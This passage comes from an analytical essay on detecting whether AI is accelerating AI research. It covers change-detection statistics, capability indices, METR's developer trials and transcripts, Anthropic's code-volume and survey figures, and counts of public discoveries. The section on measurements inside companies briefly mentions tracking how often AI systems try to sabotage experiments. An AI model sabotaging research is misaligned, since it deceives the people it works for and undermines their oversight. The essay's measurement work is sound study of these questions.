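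AI was plainly adding to spending by then. In the third quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) explains that the net contribution to growth was more modest because much of the equipment was imported, and imports are not part of American output. Computer prices were rising at an annual rate of 13.1 percent because of strong demand for chips. In the 1990s, economists inferred progress from falling chip prices. The same method would have shown a decline if applied to this quarter.

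METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. The estimate covers almost the same twelve months as the latest annual productivity figure, and American output per hour grew more slowly in those months than it has on average since 2023.

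## How long it takes to tell a new trend from noise

Even prompt and accurate statistics would not reveal a faster trend immediately, because two or three good quarters in a row may be luck. People watching for a change in trend have to decide how much evidence to wait for. If they wait for more, they raise fewer false alarms but recognize real changes later.

Quality engineers face the same choice. If a machine that should put 500 grams of flour in each bag starts to put in 501, an engineer who judges each bag separately may never notice. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page suggested adding up the small deviations instead. With this method, called the cumulative-sum test or CUSUM, engineers can calculate how long they must wait to detect a change, given the risk of false alarms they accept.

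### Adding up small deviations

As Bourazas explains in *Statistical Process Control* (2026), an observer first needs to know the usual average of a series and its standard deviation, which measures how far observations typically fall from that average. For each new observation, the observer works out z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average, and updates a running total, C:

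new C = max(0, old C + z − k)

C starts at zero, and the observer raises an alarm when C passes a threshold, h. With k = 0.5, for example, observations of 1.2, 0.3 and 1.6 move C from 0 to 0.7, then 0.5, then 1.6.

The allowance k makes the running total tend to fall back toward zero unless the average has risen by more than k. Without it, a running total of pure noise would wander further and further from zero. Resetting negative totals to zero keeps a run of low observations from building up a deficit that would hide a later rise.

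The best choice of k for detecting a rise of δ standard deviations is δ/2. Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other test with the same rate of false alarms detects a rise of that size sooner on average.

The threshold h then sets the balance between speed and false alarms. Siegmund's approximation for the average number of observations before an alarm is

(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166.

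This is the average wait for a false alarm if nothing has changed. Replacing k with k − δ gives the average delay in detecting a real rise of δ. Because k − δ is negative, the exponential term almost vanishes. As h increases, the wait for a false alarm therefore grows exponentially, while the delay in detecting a real change grows roughly linearly. Observers can make false alarms much rarer by waiting only somewhat longer.

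### Fifteen quarters or six months

Two examples apply this to productivity and to AI. Their noise levels are assumptions, and both allow one false alarm per 100 observations on average.

In the first, quarterly productivity growth, expressed as an annual rate, has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Average growth rises by 1.5 points, about the gain that AI share prices seemed to imply in 2026. That is half a standard deviation, so k is 0.25, and Bourazas gives a threshold of 4.418. The average delay is

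(e^(−2.792) + 2.792 − 1) / 0.125 ≈ 14.8 quarters,

or nearly four years. Forecasters in the 1990s were only a little slower.

In the second example, an AI capability measure normally rises by one point a month, with a standard deviation of one point. If progress doubles in speed, the average monthly gain rises by one standard deviation. Then k is 0.5, the threshold is 2.849 and the average delay is about 6.1 months.

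The delays for other rates of false alarm, using the same formula and Bourazas's thresholds, are:

| Average observations between false alarms | Delay for productivity, quarters | Delay for AI capability, months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.9 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 14.8 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 19.3 | 7.4 |
| 500 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 31.1 | 10.5 |

The comparison slightly favors the AI measure, because 100 quarters last 25 years and 100 months only about eight. Limiting the monthly measure to one false alarm in 25 years as well would mean waiting about eight months, which is still far less than four years.

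The calculation also assumes that observers already know the old average, and that each observation is independent of the one before. The second assumption is often false for real series. In one of Bourazas's examples, false alarms should come every 200 observations, but they come every 38 when half of each observation's deviation carries over to the next. AI data could easily behave like this, for instance if a new training method improves several models in a row and then stops helping.

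### How to build a capability index

A monthly measure of AI capability has to cover weak and strong models alike, which no single benchmark does for long. An easy test cannot separate two strong models that both score nearly 100 percent, and a hard one cannot separate two weak models that both score zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many tests into a capability index. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

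score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise around that point. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88 percent, and a model one unit below scores 12 percent.

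Starting from only the scores, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce them. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. When the researchers repeatedly dropped some benchmarks at random, their estimate of this rate usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64. Epoch AI, where several of them work, uses the same approach for its own index, with different units.

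A single index score can't describe a model's ability at every skill. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If a company improved only its models' coding, whether its progress appeared to speed up could therefore depend on how many coding tests the index contained.

### A simulated acceleration

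Ho and colleagues then tested whether such an index could be used to detect an acceleration. They simulated a world in which AI capability improves steadily until the start of 2027 and twice as fast from then on, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the old rate. A typical simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, with each model taking a random quarter of the benchmarks. They built an index from the simulated scores, fitted a line with one bend to the best models, and estimated the date of the bend as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a large enough factor.

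With moderate noise, they detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than anything else they varied. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, which is relevant because research automation may begin at one or two companies.

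Ho and colleagues also ran the method on simulated histories with no acceleration. It falsely reported one in 38 percent of them on average, and in 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the period observed. A prior one-in-five chance of an acceleration would therefore rise to only about 40 percent after a positive result, even if the method never missed a real one. They recommend using such a result as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence. Their method is faster than the CUSUM example partly because it allows so many false alarms.

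### Comparing curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which curves best predicted later data on four capability measures. The candidates included a straight line, a line with one bend, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, and several curves that rise ever more steeply. The steepest was a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions over the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated the process. This guards against a common problem with flexible curves, which can fit past noise closely and then predict badly.

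The three measures that had sped up were Epoch AI's capability index, a mathematics index and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. The fourth measure was an index based on a set of unusual coding tasks called WeirdML. Across the first three, fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

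Epoch AI could not tell whether progress followed two straight lines, which would mean it had moved to a faster but steady pace, or a hyperbola, which would mean it will keep accelerating. It also could not isolate which feature of reasoning models helped, because within the same few months companies began to use more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning, which rewards models for good results.

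Three positive results out of four are weaker evidence than they seem. The general index and the mathematics index share some benchmarks, so they were bound to agree to some extent. All three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics. Companies had deliberately worked on these subjects, which are especially suitable for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers.

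The exception, WeirdML, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies had not trained for such conditions, which may explain why progress on it showed no acceleration. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration.

### Raising an alarm and dating a break

Observers date a change in a trend in retrospect, using data from before and after it. While the change is happening, they have only the data collected so far, so they may not be able to detect it until long after the date they later assign to it.

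Bourazas gives an example with ten ordinary samples followed by ten from a process with a slightly higher average. The CUSUM total passes its threshold at the thirteenth sample, only the third after the change. This was lucky, because the average delay by Siegmund's formula is about 22 samples. The estimated start of the change is the first sample after the total was last at zero. Here that is the eighth sample, which is three too early because chance had already begun to push the total up.

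Something similar may have happened when Ho and colleagues applied their method to real data in late 2025. They found that capability growth sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Reasoning models did not arrive until around September. If they brought a sudden jump, as Epoch AI later found, a fitted line that could change slope but not jump would have to steepen early to match the data. Alternatively, something else may have sped up progress that spring.

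The slope had increased by a factor of 1.95, but Ho and colleagues required a factor of 2, so they would not have raised an alarm even with more than a year of later data. They also show that extending the existing trend in September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's progress only slightly.

People recognized the speed-up in stages. METR's first time-horizon results, published in March 2025, estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. METR noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but it had only six data points for this. That August, Greenblatt calculated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and judged progress somewhat faster than before, "but not much faster" (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). In early 2026, METR updated its tasks and confirmed a much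 faster trend, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from the time. Epoch AI's comparison followed in April.

If the change began with reasoning models in September 2024, the first hint came about six months later and strong evidence after about nineteen. Detection took much longer than the two to three months in the simulation, partly because real observers had fewer useful models to compare and nobody was running the test as the data came in.

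The estimated growth rate also depended on the start date. In METR's updated data, horizons doubled about every four months when the estimate started with 2024 models, and every three months when it used only 2025 models. A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3 in a year, every four months by 8, and every three months by 16. A short recent period shows a change sooner but includes fewer models. If people choose the period after looking at the chart, they will also raise more false alarms than the formulas predict, because the formulas assume a rule fixed in advance.

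The apparent trend also depends on the success rate chosen. A commenter on the same post looked at the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. On that measure, progress seemed to speed up sharply and then return to its earlier rate after OpenAI's o3 model, although models stayed above the old trend line. The post's author also expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of easy ways to expand reinforcement learning. A temporary speed-up like this can look exactly like a trend break for a year or more.

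### When the tests run out

All these methods need benchmarks that still distinguish between models, and by 2026 many no longer did. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, small differences in score correspond to large differences in capability. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a rise from 98 to 99 percent represents about 18 times as much improvement as a rise from 50 to 51 percent. A few wrongly marked questions can therefore hide real progress. On new, difficult benchmarks, so few models do well that researchers cannot estimate the difficulty accurately, and Ho and colleagues think they overestimated it.

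The time horizon reached this limit early in the year. METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 5 hours for the model before it. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. The test had few very long tasks, and for many of them METR had to guess how long a person would take. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from 2026, called for tasks that would take people between 16 hours and five days.

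Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in METR's update of 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The slowdown some had expected had not come. There was no obvious second speed-up either, although METR had found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025. An average over many months could hide a recent change, especially when the measurements are this uncertain.

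The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that grows with the length of the task would change it. For example, if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, METR would underestimate how long those tasks take an ordinary expert. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

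The time-horizon scale can also distort the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model family that improved at a constant rate would seem to speed up in the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down afterward.

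Developers can also train their models to do well on specific tests. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing recent benchmarks on which major AI companies had published scores with others on which they had not. Models seemed more capable on the first group, but only by 0.12 units, equal to two or three months of progress, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. This is some evidence against companies tuning their models to particular benchmarks. The comparison would not reveal a broader effort to improve at coding or mathematics, since that would raise scores on both groups.

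Benchmarks can understate progress too. METR did not test models inside the coding products that people used, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the post that called for longer tasks credits these products with much of the improvement in 2025. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate progress. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons estimated from capability scores were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own work, and 41 times as long as in Google's. These are different kinds of tasks, so the gap does not show that the benchmark results were wrong. But it does mean that the trend on benchmarks can speed up without an equal change in real research.

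The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment, which are closer to the parts of research that people still do best. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Experts have to grade most such work by hand, and they often disagree, so results will probably be less frequent and noisier. In the monthly example above, doubling the noise would raise the average delay from six months to fifteen.

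## Measurements made inside AI companies

Benchmarks show what a model can do in a test, but AI companies also hold records of what their models do at work, such as who wrote which code and how computing power was used. Chan and colleagues, most of them at the AI governance centre GovAI, proposed 14 ways to measure the automation of AI research and its effects. Companies would have to collect most of the data themselves. Several of the measures concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. The eight in the table relate more directly to how much of the research AI does.

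| Indicator | Likely timing | What automation would do | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Leading | Raise scores on research tasks | Test answers in the training data, a better test setup |
| Human-AI comparison trials | Leading | Bring AI alone level with people who use AI | Choice of tasks, skill of the people |
| AI permissions | Leading or coincident | Let AI take more actions without approval | Looser rules, exceptions nobody records |
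| Staff surveys | Coincident | Raise reported gains | Novelty, rising expectations |
| Researchers' time | Coincident | Shift hours from doing research to directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Split of compute | Coincident | Send more to AI agents working inside the company | Customer demand, more efficient models |
| Capital's share of spending | Lagging | Raise compute costs relative to pay | Bigger training runs, chip prices |
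| Headcount | Lagging | Eventually reduce it | Funding, the job market, changes of strategy |

Chan and colleagues call capability tests leading indicators and many of their other measures lagging indicators. The finer ordering in the table is an inference from what each measure records.

Early indicators show what AI could do, which may be well ahead of what it does. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, but METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. A model that scores 80 percent might therefore produce acceptable fixes only about 40 percent of the time. Permissions have a similar weakness. A company may require a person to approve every large training run, but this provides little oversight if the person always approves.

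Spending figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $3 billion on computing for research, making compute 75 percent of the total. If it doubles the size of all its experiments and training runs, compute spending rises to $6 billion and its share to 86 percent, even if AI does none of the research. Data on how the company divides its compute between uses helps distinguish this kind of growth from automation, which would increase the use of finished models by the company's own staff and agents. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing this internal use with use by customers, since both would rise if the company were just growing.

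Headcount may even rise at first as research is automated. As long as some steps need people, AI makes each person who can do those steps more valuable, so a company could automate most of its research and still hire. A growing research staff is therefore poor evidence that little has been automated.

Another of the 14 measures, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given test score, comes closest to measuring the pace of progress itself. This fall should steepen if AI helps researchers find better methods faster, but it would also steepen if people found them faster without AI.

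### METR's developer trials

The most direct way to measure uplift is to let people use AI for some of their work, chosen at random, and compare the results. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects in advance, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

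The finding of a slowdown applied to the tools of early 2025 and was soon out of date. METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for ten developers from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Taken at face value, neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

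METR (2026) did not take the study's measurements at face value, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some declined to join. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty hours by hand.

A trial can miss much of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most. A hypothetical developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, three take two hours each and the other seven take nine hours each, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 69, or by 31 percent. If she keeps the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, METR sees a cut from 70 hours to 63, or 10 percent.

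As AI improves, people have more reason to hold tasks back from the study, so the measured effect could stay small while the real one grew. METR also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Some developers ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable", but concludes that newer models speed developers up.

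METR has considered paying more for shorter experiments, setting the tasks itself, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The last option would stop developers from withholding particular tasks but discourage even more of them from joining. An AI company could order its researchers to take part, but they would then have to do much of their work without its best tools.

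### Eight times as much code

Companies can measure how much code their engineers produce without asking anyone to stop using AI. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code, not just suggest it. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level. The company's introduction to the same figures gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which would include part of the rise. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

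Kwa nevertheless argued that uplift was probably above two. The basic estimate of about 2.8 is eight raised to the power of one-half, because it assumes that researchers spent half their time on code before AI. That share was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable. A share of one-third would give an uplift of exactly two, and a share of two-thirds would give four.

The estimate also depends on how well extra code can replace other work, such as thinking or reading. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, and higher values mean that one can more easily stand in for the other. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, then

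uplift = (0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5)^(1/(σ−1)).

When σ is 2, this is simply half of g plus one half. Kwa did not know g, but could work it out from the eightfold rise. If g is 4.8, uplift is 2.9. It then pays researchers to spend 83 percent of their time on code instead of 50 percent, so they produce 4.8 × 83/50, or about eight times as much. The same calculation for other values of σ gives:

| σ | Productivity of an hour of coding | Share of time now spent on code | Uplift |
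|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers could have produced eight times as much code only if coding became extremely fast, which left them more time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, much of the extra code came from spending more time coding. These effects nearly cancel when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to the eightfold rise here. For a much larger or smaller rise, σ would matter more. A company that tracked its researchers' time could check which row it was in. Kwa thought the top row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spent more than 3.5 percent of their time coding.

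The weaker assumptions are about the code itself. The calculation treats every new line as equal in value to an old one, but if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to a 4.4-fold rise, and the estimate that allows for unimportant code falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.

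People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. At METR, one person built a tool to draw all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and another redid a project's entire statistical analysis as a single sanity check. The model accounts for some of this, because in it each extra piece of code is worth less than the last. But the model is also based on the assumption that researchers divide their time to make the most progress, and they may write more code partly because it has become fun.

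When researchers spend half their time on code, an uplift above two requires the real amount of code to rise more than fourfold. If the real rise is only half of Anthropic's figure, the conclusion therefore no longer holds. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, thought this quite possible. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real rise is only about 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 by the same formula. Rush also objected to drawing so much from a single measure.

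Kwa replied, first, that wordiness cannot explain much of the growth after the end of 2025, because AI already wrote most of the code by then. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the one after. Second, the estimate assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic figure would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. The first reply does not address low-value code, which could well have grown as coding became easier. The code figures make it hard to believe that AI was giving Anthropic's researchers no help, but they cannot distinguish an uplift of 1.6 from one of 3.

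### What staff believe

In Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll, the median answer was that researchers produced four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it is unclear how to interpret such a number. Read literally, it means the company would do as well without AI if every technical employee could fit four hours of work into each hour. People who answer a quick poll may have something much looser in mind.

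People often confuse speed with value. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour, when it would have taken a week by hand, has worked about 40 times as fast. If the chart hardly matters to the project, she has added little value. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both between February and April 2026. The median answer was 3 times for speed, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of the value questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

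Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven people answered at least two of the value questions with a figure of ten or more. METR could look at public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, in which developers misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, and knowing this may have made them more accurate or just more cautious. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

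METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or people who study productivity. Neither change would remove the bias, but a company that asked the same question every few months could see whether the answers were rising. To conclude that AI's help was growing, it would have to assume that staff misjudged that help by about the same factor each time.

The way a company surveys its employees can also push their answers down. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, mainly criticized a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, because most of its tests of whether models could work on their own had become too easy.

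The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would have ticked that box whether they all thought the chance was 40 percent or zero. The survey began with a statement to staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model belonged in a higher risk category, and the question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

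Five people still chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to discuss what they had meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. From the summaries it received, METR had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, but people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

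METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model could automate a whole field of research. It recommended that future surveys include more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance".

### Time saved in coding sessions

Coding tools save a transcript of each session, so a company can also study how its staff work without interrupting them. METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. One AI model summarized each session, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful results by hand. METR measured the time actually spent by counting every ten-minute period in which the person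 had typed a message. Dividing the estimated time by the time spent gave a time savings factor between 1.5 and 13, depending on the person.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on uplift. The transcripts leave out work people did without the tool. Someone who spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, an uplift of 2.5 rather than 4. The sessions also include work that people would otherwise have skipped. Such work made up 27 percent of what Anthropic staff did with Claude, according to an internal survey.

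The AI model's time estimates are uncertain too. METR compared them with 34 human estimates and found that they were usually within a factor of two or three, and more often too high than too low. Several staff members also estimated their own time savings over a few days, and all their estimates were lower than the figures calculated from transcripts. Since people tend to overrate how much AI helps them, this is fairly good support for treating the transcript figures as an upper bound.

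The person with the largest saving averaged more than two agents running at a time, while most of the others averaged little more than one. Running agents in parallel may make people more productive, or it may lead them to start more work of little value, and the transcripts alone are not enough to tell which. If it does make people more productive, the 2025 trial did not capture the gain, because its developers did one task at a time.

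### Which measures move first

As AI research is automated, test scores should rise first. Next, agents inside the company would probably get more permissions and use more compute, and then researchers would spend their days differently. Code volume also rises early. It was already climbing at Anthropic in 2025, and METR dates the start of faster progress there to October of that year. Compute efficiency can improve only once the extra work has produced better methods, and headcount might not fall until people are no longer needed for any important step.

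Code volume is also among the easiest measures to misread, because an eightfold rise in code can be mistaken for an eightfold gain in productivity. The share of time researchers spend on coding is less obviously misleading, but it can move in either direction. In Kwa's model, it could fall to 17 percent or rise to 83 percent with almost the same uplift. Someone who expected automation to free researchers from coding would misread the rise.

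A large acceleration could also leave most of these numbers almost unchanged, as Amdahl's law implies. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company where setting the direction of research is the only step people still do. If AI took over that step too, progress could speed up dramatically while the indicators rose only slightly.

Combining several measures helps only if they don't all go wrong for the same reason. Code volume, transcripts and surveys about speed all give inflated figures when people use AI for work that hardly matters, so they can agree and still be wrong. Compute efficiency avoids this problem because useless code doesn't reduce the compute needed to train a model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic drew on model performance, training compute, staffing data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

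## What the public record of discoveries shows

People outside Anthropic could count discoveries, many of which leave a dated public record, even though they could not check the staffing data or the interviews that METR used. If AI speeds up research, the rate of discoveries should rise.

*Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published in August 2026 by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, examines series of discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether each became steeper around January 2026. This test does not require knowing whether AI made any particular discovery, because a programmer who finds twice as many bugs with AI's help raises the total just as an autonomous agent would, even if nobody mentions AI. But a steeper slope does not show what caused it.

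### Software flaws and open problems

Reported software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, rose the most sharply. The last column below scales each partial count for 2026 up to a full year.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Marked as AI finds in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 | 8 times |
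| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 | 2.5 times |

Discoveries credited to AI make up more than half of the increase at cURL and OpenSSL, but much less at Firefox and Microsoft. Some people may not have mentioned using AI, and others may have searched harder with older methods because they feared attackers with AI.

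The number of dangerous flaws probably rose less than the total. METR found that severe flaws generally increased more slowly than minor ones. The security firm VulnCheck counted 45 percent more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more that attackers had used. Attackers can take months or years to use a flaw, so the 10 percent figure may still rise.

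METR thought an acceleration in mathematics was likely but hard to measure. Researchers posted 377 combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July. The number of papers is a poor measure of discoveries, though, because AI also makes it easier to write up minor results.

Lists of open problems are a better guide, since mathematicians chose the problems before anyone knew which ones AI could solve. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100. People solved 13 of them between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. In the roughly eight months after Green revised the list in December 2025, three more solutions appeared, two of them with AI, although one settled only half of a problem. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, the chance of three or more in eight months would be about one in eight.

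The list of problems left by Paul Erdős is much longer, but its dates are unreliable. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that hosts the list, warns that the dates show when a problem's status changed on the site, which can be decades after somebody solved it. METR's reconstruction also shows a rise in 2024 that METR could not explain.

### The race to train a small model

Finding better algorithms is closer to AI research than finding software flaws or proving theorems, because much of that research aims to get the same performance from less computing. METR tracked seven series of algorithmic improvements and found no clear acceleration in any of them. For example, the chess program Stockfish, tested on fixed hardware, gained about 50 rating points a year from 2013 to 2026 with no sign of speeding up. Some of the series could hardly have shown an acceleration because they had so few recent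 data points. The record in a text compression contest had not been broken since October 2023, and a commercial program for solving optimization problems had only one release a year.

The most relevant series comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024. Entrants train a small language model on eight chips of a fixed type until it predicts unseen text to a set standard, and the shortest training time wins. They improve the model's design, its training method and the low-level code that runs on the chips, as researchers at AI companies do. One entrant's training method, Muon, later helped train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

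*Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) classifies the 77 records that entrants had set by March 2026. Together these cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Most of the speedup came from catching up with existing research. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it 3 times faster, and ideas invented for the contest made it 1.6 times faster. About a third of the records after January 2025 used new ideas, compared with one of the first 20. The end of this catching up could therefore change the rate of improvement and could hide a real gain from AI.

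Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged none of their ideas deep, though one agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. Recent human records were often no deeper, so four cases cannot show that AI has shallower ideas. By August, five records credited an AI agent alongside a person. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek foresaw "at least a few nights of good sleep ahead", noting how much computing people had already spent on the contest for so little.

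The whole contest took a modest amount of human work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours for each one-percent speedup, most of them spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold speedup they had reached by then took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person.

AI agents could repeat much of this kind of work on their own. In August 2026, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a study by the AI company Prime Intellect, tested 18 models on a version of the contest that aims for the fewest training steps. People had cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,600. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 2,726 after almost nine days, which is 82 percent of the way to the human record. GPT-5.5 got only 8 percent of the way. None of the 153 runs beat the record, and some of the ideas that reduced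 the step count may have been in the models' training data.

### Why efficiency seemed to lag

METR found the flat efficiency series puzzling. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported new best results on all five optimization problems they tried, using a simple model and little computing. If new records were that easy to set, many others should have fallen. Part of the explanation may be that people rarely announce failures. METR (2026) had warned in July that reports of AI contributions to such problems were biased towards successes.

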